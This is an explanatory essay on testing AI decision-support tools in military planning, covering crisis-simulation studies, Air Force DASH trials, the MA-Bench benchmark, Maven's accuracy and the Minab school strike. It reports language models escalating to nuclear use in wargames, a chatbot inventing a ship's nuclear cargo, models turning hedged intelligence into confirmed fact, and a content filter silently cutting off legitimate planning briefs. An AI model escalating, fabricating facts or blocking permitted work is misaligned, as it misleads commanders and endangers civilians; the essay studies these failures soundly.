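Language models can also write the comparison that the commander reads. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes a system that turns simulation results into reports with charts and recommendations. The data came from five versions of a scenario, each run ten times. Three people and three language models graded the reports, with weights of 0.3 for accuracy, 0.2 for completeness, 0.3 for practicality and 0.2 for attractive layout, so raising a report's layout score from 7 to 10 adds as much to its total as raising its accuracy score from 7 to 9. The system's reports scored higher than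 those from a single prompt, but the grades do not measure whether a commander who followed the recommendations would have done better.

### Options that never reach the list

Suppose there is also an option C, which scores 4 on all three criteria. Its total is 4.0 with either set of weights, so it beats both A and B. If the software never generates C, the commander sees only a close choice between A and B. Checking the scores, weights and arithmetic would not reveal that C is missing. Someone has to think of it independently, and a short list with totals beside each option gives a busy officer little reason to try.

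Some options are missing because of how the software is designed. COA-GPT, for example, could give a unit only two kinds of order, and neither was to wait. Other options are missing because whoever wrote the list left them out. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) normally asked language models to choose from fixed options, but repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. In questions about arms control, where the only other choices were to cooperate or not, they rejected both in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

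Two experts compared the 40 alternatives with the original lists. For 28 of the alternatives, at least one expert thought the closest listed option was the one the model usually chose. Most of the alternatives were therefore variations on a listed option, often with an added condition or fallback. But such a condition could make an option acceptable to a commander.

### What language models choose in a crisis

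Software that leaves out cautious options, or ranks them low, could push a staff toward escalation without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested language models for this tendency in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, which they ran ten times, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated most severely.

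*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human players in a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion among the players or just list the players' actions.

The concern also applies to newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Even when losing, the models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

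GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times, and in two of those cases the game had randomly replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

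Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test with less alarming results. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, while threats made up 8 to 22 percent of responses, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

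Part of the contrast with Payne's 95 percent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which either side ever used a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. That is still far below 95 percent, so the competitive setting probably mattered as well.

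### Do the games reward escalation?

Some of these games make escalation the winning move, so a model that launches a nuclear strike may simply be playing well. The game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) is deliberately designed this way. The model advises a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that cannot retaliate, a launch always wins, and the prompt does not mention civilians. Payne also describes the crises in *AI Arms and Influence* as artificial, with victory conditions taken from game theory.

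The incentives do not fully explain the models' behavior, because models facing the same incentives behaved differently. Touchent tested nine models, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. In English, when the two sides were level or the model's side was ahead, GPT-5.2 launched every time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Some models also behaved differently depending on the language. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. A real staff's request may share some of the features that encourage escalation in these games, such as a deadline and an instruction to win.

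*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can reduce the models' tendency to escalate themselves. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and ran each version ten times. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its output less random, by lowering its temperature setting almost to zero, cut the score by 48 percent.

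These effects are large for such simple changes, but they come from one small model, and the countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it cannot show whether the calmer advice was better. If fewer than 50 words can make a model much less aggressive, a careless or aggressive prompt might do the opposite. The person who writes the prompt can therefore influence the plan as much as the person who sets the weights.

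### The same question, different answers

A staff officer who asks a language model for a recommendation usually sees one answer, but asking again might produce a different one. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

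Fixed options could exaggerate a model's inconsistency if two of them are nearly the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) avoided this by letting five models write their own advice to a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers ran 20 simulations for each model, collected 20 answers in each, and compared every pair of answers. Their score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated anything from 0.25 up as a real difference in meaning. All five models gave answers that differed in meaning.

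Turning down the temperature does not solve this. Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, the answers could differ more than repeated answers to an identical prompt did at the normal temperature. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words could therefore receive different advice, and each would get a stable answer if they repeated their own wording.

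Repeated requests may produce an option that the first one missed, which is useful when a staff wants ideas, but this variation is a problem when the staff wants a recommendation, because the top option may be there by chance. Asking several times, in different words, helps in both cases. If the same option keeps coming first, the staff at least knows that the ranking is stable. If the order changes, the commander should see that before choosing.

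None of these crisis studies reproduces staff work, in which officers ask for several options, question the assumptions and rewrite the plan. In some, a model played a country or its leader, and in others it gave a recommendation that nobody questioned or revised. The studies also tested general-purpose models without the documents, tools and instructions that a military system would add. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether officers would be more consistent or more restrained than the models. Trials in which officers judge the software's plans, such as the Air Force's DASH experiments, come closer to actual use.

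## What tests show about reliability, and what they cannot show

The US Air Force has tested weapon-pairing and planning software with military crews in a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each trial lasts two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. Several teams of programmers write tools for one step of battle management, which means directing aircraft and weapons during a fight, and crews use the tools in a simulation. Most public information about the results comes from press releases and interviews with the officers in charge, who have given more detail about the software's speed than about its mistakes.

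### DASH-2: pairing weapons with targets

For DASH-2, a July 2025 wargame on weapon-target pairing, six companies and one team of Air Force programmers built tools that read an incoming task and ranked the weapons that could carry it out. The choices included aircraft, Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber tools. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, which draws on a visit to the event, describes programmers sitting next to the crews during 45-minute runs and using the crews' comments to improve the software. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared crews working alone with crews using the tools.

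The software was far faster than a human crew. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the trials, said it generated 10 options in about 8 seconds, while a crew took 16 minutes to generate three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In the official press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley gives the software's time as under ten seconds and reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

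These figures are hard to reconcile. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as 8 seconds, but Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster. His figure may include the time a person needs to read the list and choose. He also described a thirtyfold increase in the number of solutions, while Claude's 10 options against three is about a threefold increase. Without a published method, nobody outside the program can tell which comparison each number comes from.

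The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Henley reported that the software was "on par with human performance", and Ohlund said that its error rate was similar to that of humans, but neither gave the rate. Ohlund also said that one company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent by fixing a single algorithm. The higher figure is an estimate, while the 70 percent is closer to a test result.

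If 70 percent of recommendations are valid, a list of 300 for one problem would contain 90 bad ones. Those might not matter much if the system reliably ranked them at the bottom, since an officer with a minute to decide will look at the top few. The most useful figure would therefore be how often the top recommendation was valid, which the Air Force has not published.

Claude was more cautious than the press release, telling The War Zone that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that two weeks was too short to build in "checks and balances". Claude's example was the infrared-guided weapon proposed for cloudy weather. Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager, said that tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. These accounts can all be true if the crews' own options had about as many faults, in which case "on par" would mean that both were often wrong.

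### DASH-3: generating courses of action

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with a harder task. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Seven teams again supplied the software. The official release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reported that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The crews took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

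The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the average or the other tools' scores. Choosing the best tool by its test score also tends to exaggerate how good it is. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, 85 percent of each tool's plans were viable, and judges assessed 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the top score would average about 93 percent, and it would be at least 97 percent in 29 percent of such trials. The numbers in this example are invented because the Air Force did not say how many plans the judges assessed. Even an 85 percent tool would still far outperform the crews.

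The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The published accounts do not identify the judges, define "viable", or describe what was wrong with the rejected plans. They also do not report whether the judges knew which plans came from software, knowledge that could have unintentionally biased them for or against those plans.

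Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to be careful with the human score. The trial deliberately took crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, including tables of weapon performance, and often forgot or misremembered it. The 48 percent score therefore reflects people doing unfamiliar work in a hurry, and is weak evidence of how an experienced staff would perform in its own field.

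The winning software also had an advantage because its developers had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. In a war, someone would have to do that again whenever the data changed, and a mistake at that stage would affect every plan.

The trial also left out much of the weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2. Henley reported that the simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), which is encouraging, but a tool could still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day without inventing anything.

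Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If each step were done correctly 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent and uncorrected, about two-thirds of plans would be free of errors.

In May 2026, the Air Force began joining steps together in a trial called MASH. The software identified what could be done about a target, paired it with a weapon, and then added the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that the crews acted as the expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is useful for improving the software, but it is a poor way to grade it because the evaluators had helped to shape what they were judging. One captain said that a week earlier a task had taken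 the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the tool now let them finish five or six in that time. Some of that gain may have come from the team's week of practice.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the MASH data was still "ongoing" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the release for the most recent DASH trial, gives no accuracy or viability figures. Veteran operators from the laboratory that runs the program wrote the scenarios for that trial.

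### MA-Bench: what a staff brief leaves out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about its method than the Air Force has published about its own. The test, released in October 2026, covers mission analysis, the first step in staff planning. It uses ten fictional crises involving real countries. For each, a language model receives ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. Some of the reports are unconfirmed and some of the figures conflict, as they would in a real headquarters.

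Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten crises. Most name points a sound brief should make, and the rest name specific mistakes it should avoid. In one crisis, over Cuba, the president has declared a no-fly zone to protect civilians and has also ordered planning for regime change, which would need a separate decision. One requirement is that the brief state that the no-fly zone exists, and another is that it recognize the tension between the two efforts and keep them apart.

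The best of the 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the requirements right, and the weakest got 38 percent. Among the 16 models in the main comparison, the share of required points that appeared in the briefs depended on how much reasoning they needed:

| Where the point comes from | Share of points made |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Combined from several facts | 49% |
| Inferred by judgment | 33% |

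The models did best at listing what the force must and must not do, where they made 72 percent of the points. They did worst at working out what the commander would need to know before deciding, where they made 31 percent. Giving a model more time to reason changed its score by no more than 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and sometimes lowered it.

Six in ten of the missed points were outright omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were false or unsupported statements. These shares are approximate because the keyword search used to sort the failures could not classify 28 percent of them. In the Cuba crisis, one document lists seven governments that have offered help or agreed to receive refugees. Claude Opus 5 cited the passage three times in one brief but wrote only of "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would have found them correct but might never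 have learned which governments to contact.

The models also made mistakes that they should have avoided, such as treating a moderately confident intelligence judgment as a confirmed fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count three to five of these in the average brief, about two of them critical. This count is the least secure number in the study. GPT-5.6 graded the briefs, and the researchers checked its grades against those of four trained military planners on a sample of requirements. The sample included 22 possible critical mistakes on which most planners gave the same grade. The planners found that the mistake was present in two of these cases, while GPT-5.6 found it in ten. The grading instructions were confusing because a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present, and the researchers later corrected 13 items on which it meant the opposite. That probably explains some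 of the gap, but the count could still be too high.

The word limit also lowered the scores. Without it, the average model gained about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.51 to 0.70, so the models could produce some of the material they had left out of a brief of normal length. The limit is reasonable because choosing what to include is part of staff work, although a headquarters could ask for a longer brief and have someone search it.

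A model can also fail by not answering. A content filter cut off nine of the 50 briefs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote, without explanation. All nine were in two of the ten crises. The researchers graded these briefs as they stood, since a staff would have had to use them that way.

MA-Bench has no human scores for comparison. A planning team would need a week or more to write one brief, so the researchers had the experts write requirements instead. A human staff might score 90 percent or 55 percent. The results show which points the models miss, but not whether the models do worse than the officers they would assist.

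Scale AI, where three of the four authors work, sells planning software built around language models to the military, so it has some interest in showing that a model given a single prompt is not enough. Its sponsored page on Defense One, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises results from the Thunderforge program at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The researchers did release the documents, requirements, briefs and individual grades, so a skeptic can grade the briefs again.

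### Plans have no answer key

To measure an error rate, evaluators need to know the right answers, which engineers call the ground truth. They can usually find out whether a photograph shows a tank, but they cannot look up the right plan for protecting a disabled ship. Nobody carried out the DASH plans, and even a real operation shows the result of only the chosen option. A bad plan may also succeed because the enemy blundered.

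With no answer key, tests have to rely on expert judgment, and experts disagree. In MA-Bench, the four planners graded 190 items and split two against two on 26. Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging narrow questions, such as whether a brief mentioned a particular tension. Experts have more room to disagree about whether an entire course of action makes tactical sense.

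A different panel might have changed both DASH-3 scores. Stricter judges would probably have lowered both, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 49 percentage points between them. A preference for tidy, complete plans in the software's format could explain more of the gap, so blind grading would have helped.

A single percentage also weights every failure equally. A plan that sends a tanker aircraft to its station ten minutes late and a plan that bombs a hospital could each count as one nonviable plan. MA-Bench weights critical points at 9, important ones at 5 and minor ones at 2. Those weights are also a choice, but they are published, and removing them barely changes the models' ranking.

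Some parts of a plan have right and wrong answers. A simple program can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel, whether a missile can reach its target, or whether a unit has orders to be in two places at once. Engineers can run such checks on millions of generated plans with little effort. The remaining questions are harder, such as whether the enemy will react as the staff expects and whether the gain is worth the likely deaths.

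### Object recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Object recognition is easier to score than planning, but scores can depend heavily on test conditions, as results for the Maven Smart System show. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven was roughly 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still cited these figures two years later, although the system had changed considerably by then.

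Earlier figures for Maven's accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began in December 2017, Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

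"Accuracy" can mean the share of targets that software finds or the share of its detections that are correct. Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 100 are vehicles, and the software draws a box around each object it identifies as a vehicle. It finds 80 of the vehicles, or 80 percent. It also mistakes 10 percent of the other 900 objects for vehicles, which adds 90 false detections. Of the 170 boxes on the screen, 90 are wrong, or 53 percent. If vehicles were rarer, a larger share of the boxes would be wrong, even if the software's error rates for vehicles and for other objects stayed the same. An officer deciding whether to trust a box needs to know what share of the boxes are wrong, and an overall accuracy figure does not give that.

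Performance also drops when the surroundings change. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that early in the war in Ukraine, Maven was not adapted to snow or to tanks. Maven began to find Russian vehicles after developers collected new images and retrained the algorithms overnight, but the earlier tests had not prevented the failure.

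A program's confidence score may be high even when its answer is wrong. Livingstone reports that in 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 percent. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the tool had been trained on the wrong data. A program usually learns its confidence scores and its answers from the same kind of data, so both can be wrong in the same cases.

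*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine language models on 136 tactical scenarios based on wars since 1945 and found that the constraints of real deployment severely worsened their decisions. A model that does well on a remote server with perfect information may do much worse on the smaller computers available near the front.

### Enemies and software both change

An enemy can look for the conditions in which the software fails and then create them. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, lists decoys along with snow and dense foliage among things that hinder Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when the targets are in the open.

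A program's average error rate in testing may not predict its error rate against an enemy who adapts. Suppose that a program misidentifies 1 percent of vehicles in testing, and that all of its errors involve one pattern of netting that few vehicles use. If the enemy discovers this and puts the netting on all its vehicles, the error rate could approach 100 percent without any change to the software. Testers can hire people to search for such weaknesses before the enemy does. But if they find none, that shows only that those people did not find a weakness in the time they had.

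The software also changes, often after the test. Ohlund wants the Air Force to be able to swap one company's tool for another's as better versions appear, and an Air Force Research Laboratory program connected different companies' tools during MASH. This encourages competition but multiplies the combinations that need testing. If seven teams each supplied a tool for each of the three functions in MASH, there would be 343. Two tools that work well separately can fail together, for example if one reports distances in nautical miles and the other reads them as kilometers.

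Maven has gone through larger changes. Manson says it could process around 1,000 targets a day before developers added large language models and 5,000 afterward, according to GZERO Media (2026). The Pentagon's order to remove Claude required another change. The accuracy figures reported in 2024 cannot apply to all of these versions. Freezing the software would have kept old test results relevant but left Maven unable to recognize tanks in the snow. A more practical policy is to keep a fixed set of tests, rerun them after every update, and add new problems as conditions change.

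### How many problems are enough?

Suppose that a tool solves 20 independent test problems without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a perfect score on $n$ problems is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, by setting that chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

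For 20 problems, the answer is about 14 percent. A tool that fails one time in seven would still get a perfect score in about one test out of 20, so a perfect score is not strong evidence that it fails less often than that. The limit falls slowly as the test grows:

| Problems solved without a failure | Highest failure rate still consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
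| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a system solves every test problem without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of problems gives roughly the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 problems with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high in a large war. If each of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran had depended on one software recommendation, that rate would have meant about 13 bad recommendations in total. A rate of 14 percent would have meant about 48 a day. Not every bad recommendation leads to a bad strike, since some are merely inefficient and people may catch others.

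The 6,000 solutions in DASH-2 might seem to meet the standard easily, but they came from only about 20 problems. If a tool ignores cloud, it may recommend unsuitable weapons over and over for the same cloudy target, and all of those answers contain one mistake. With 300 answers to each of 20 problems, the number of independent trials that they are worth is roughly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{6{,}000}{1 + 299\rho}$$

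Here $\rho$ measures how strongly answers to the same problem succeed or fail together. The test is equivalent to 6,000 independent trials if the answers are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) and to 20 if answers to the same problem always succeed or fail together ($\rho = 1$). The Air Force has not published the data needed to estimate $\rho$, but even a modest value of 0.1 would reduce the test to about 190 trials, and 0.5 would reduce it to about 40.

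Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues correctly treated the ten crises as their sample, not the 1,020 briefs they graded in their main tests. As a result, their scores have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, and the researchers do not claim to distinguish between models with neighboring scores. Muse Spark's score of 0.57 is clearly better than the lowest score, 0.30, but its lead over the next few models could be due to the choice of crises.

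At DASH-2's rate of 20 problems an hour, the software would need only 150 hours to run 3,000 problems. It would be harder to write 3,000 realistic problems that differ in ways that matter, and to find experts to judge the answers. If three experts each spent ten minutes on every answer, the judging alone would take 1,500 hours of their time. The testing that proposed laws would require before use involves the same work.

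The calculation also assumes that the test problems are a fair sample of the problems in a future war. Three thousand successes in the desert would not have shown how well Maven would work in the jungle. Evaluators can partly address this with other evidence, such as a proof that a weapon-pairing solver finds the best assignment for its inputs, or automatic checks of fuel and range. Such evidence leaves less to test by sampling, but it does not cover the commander's assumptions about the enemy.

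### Human staffs have not passed such a test either

A defender of the software can reply that no army has ever required a planning team to solve 3,000 independent problems before letting it plan an operation. The crews in DASH-3 produced viable plans less than half the time, and the analysts whom the Pentagon compared with Maven were wrong 16 percent of the time. One of Maven's team members told Manson that "The machine can't be worse than a human". Manson told Bateman that before Maven, five people could watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. Kraus reports that during one early raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had overlooked.

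A tool does not have to be perfect to be worth using. If it makes fewer serious mistakes than the staff it assists, refusing to use it because nobody can prove a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 could lead to avoidable deaths. But a machine can also do worse than people, as Maven did against analysts in the Pentagon's own comparison. A useful test compares how well the same staff does familiar work with and without a particular tool. The DASH trials are close to that design, but their published results mostly compare the software's output with that of crews doing unfamiliar work.

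Armies have other reasons to trust a staff. Officers have records from years of exercises and operations, and a commander can question them about a plan and learn which officers tend to be overconfident. Software can build a record too, but each major update makes the old record less informative. Every headquarters that uses the same version of a program may also make the same mistake at the same time, whereas different staffs tend to make different mistakes.

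Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-network programs, has suggested limiting AI at first to narrow tasks where officers have a good sense of what the answer should look like, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That would let people catch errors that testing missed. It would also give up some of the benefit, because the crews in DASH-2 valued the software for suggesting weapons they would not have thought of. An Air Force sergeant with no training in naval or space systems may welcome such a suggestion but has little basis for judging it.

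Even if a new tool leaves the error rate unchanged, it can increase harm by increasing the number of targets. If 1 percent of targets are wrong and the tool raises the number a staff processes from 1,000 to 5,000 a day, the number of wrong targets rises from 10 to 50 a day.

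## How a wrong fact becomes a wrong strike

Several people handle a target before a strike, but they can usually catch a mistake in its military database entry only by checking another source. On the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab. American records still described the site as part of a naval base, about ten years after a fence had gone up between the two.

### Small error rates along a chain

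Suppose that a target passes through five stages. An analyst identifies the site, a clerk enters it in a database, a planner puts it on a list, a specialist chooses the weapon and aiming point, and an officer approves the strike. If each stage is right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904$$

About 10 percent of targets therefore have an error in at least one stage, although no single stage is wrong more than 2 percent of the time. A force that struck 1,000 targets in a day would make at least one error on about 96 of them.

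Many of those errors, such as a misspelled name, would be harmless. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects them. If people caught half of each stage's errors, about 5 percent of targets would still have at least one. If the errors always fell on the same targets, only 2 percent of targets would have any, but those targets would have an error at every stage.

An early error can do great damage even if everyone afterward does their job correctly. A specialist who receives a school's coordinates labeled as a naval base will choose a missile suited to a naval base and aim it accurately at the school.

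### Two reviewers, one record

The obvious remedy is a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 percent. If they read the same out-of-date record and miss the same errors, 10 percent still get through. The general formula is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, 5.5 percent of errors get past both reviewers, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent.

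Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through. If each reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking, each might miss 15 percent of errors, compared with 10 percent for one careful reviewer. If they miss the same errors, all 15 percent get through.

Adding reviewers helps catch errors missed through inattention, but not errors in the record itself. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 of every 100 errors, 2 through inattention and 8 because no one could detect them from the record alone. A second reviewer working from the same record would catch nearly all of the errors missed through inattention. Even ten reviewers would miss the other 8.

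A mediocre check that uses a different source does much better. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, and a clerk who looks up every site on a public map misses 30 percent. If their misses are unrelated, only 3 percent of errors get past both.

Software can make one source look like two. An officer who finds a site in the database and then again near the top of a recommended target list may feel more confident, but the list adds no evidence about what the building is if the program worked from the same database.

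### What a staff drops when time is short

Rereading a target's file takes about a minute. Gathering new evidence takes longer, because someone has to obtain a new satellite image, ask another agency or study who lives nearby. Twenty analysts can reread the files on 1,000 targets in under an hour, but spending half an hour on a new image of each site would take them 25 hours.

A commander who wants the list in two hours can have checks that share a source, but not independent ones. Time pressure therefore tends to remove the independent checks, yet the process can look just as careful because it may have as many signatures as before.

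Planning software adds to this problem when it speeds up only the work on information already in the system. It could also speed up the search for new evidence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes computer-vision tools that compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. But reviewers usually request this comparison after noticing something odd, so they may never request one for a site that looks normal in the file.

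Files also become less reliable with age, even if no one makes a mistake. If 1 percent of sites change use each year, about 7 percent of entries are wrong after seven years and 18 percent after twenty. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting from the Los Angeles Times.

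### How a caveat disappears

An analyst might write that a site is "probably a naval facility, judging by images from 2013". A clerk enters "naval facility" in the site-type field and puts the date in another field. A planner copies the name and coordinates into a list. Ranking software then treats the label as certain because its formula doesn't account for uncertainty. By the time an officer sees the target, the word "probably" is gone, although nobody decided to remove it and each person had a good reason to be brief.

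Leaving out uncertainty matters more when a target depends on several judgments. Suppose analysts are 80 percent sure that a building is military, 80 percent sure that troops still use it and 80 percent sure that no civilians are inside. If the judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51 percent. A list that presents the three judgments as facts makes the target look far safer to strike than it is.

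Language models can drop caveats in the same way, as when the models in MA-Bench treated a moderately confident judgment as confirmed. They can also supply a false fact with no caveat. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship, which the US military then nearly boarded.

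People can infer more from an accurate detection than the evidence supports. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) retells the account of a survivor, Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the vehicle's presence near the raid was poor evidence of a threat.

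### The school in Minab

The error at Minab began with a change to the site. In satellite images from 2013, the school building stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Torpey, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, says the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

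In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main target database, so the people who later planned the strike never saw the note. Torpey credits this finding to Bloomberg, while The Decoder credits it to the Los Angeles Times. Both accounts probably draw on the same reporting, because The Decoder's summary mentions questions that Bloomberg put to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

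The agency runs the main database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. By 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the fence and the playground markings had appeared. If both reports are right, the imagery already contained evidence of the school. Newer imagery might not have helped unless someone had compared it with older imagery or looked for signs of civilian use.

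Before the war, staff at US Central Command assembled targets for a large opening attack. Senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab adds that the warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted users to reverify old intelligence.

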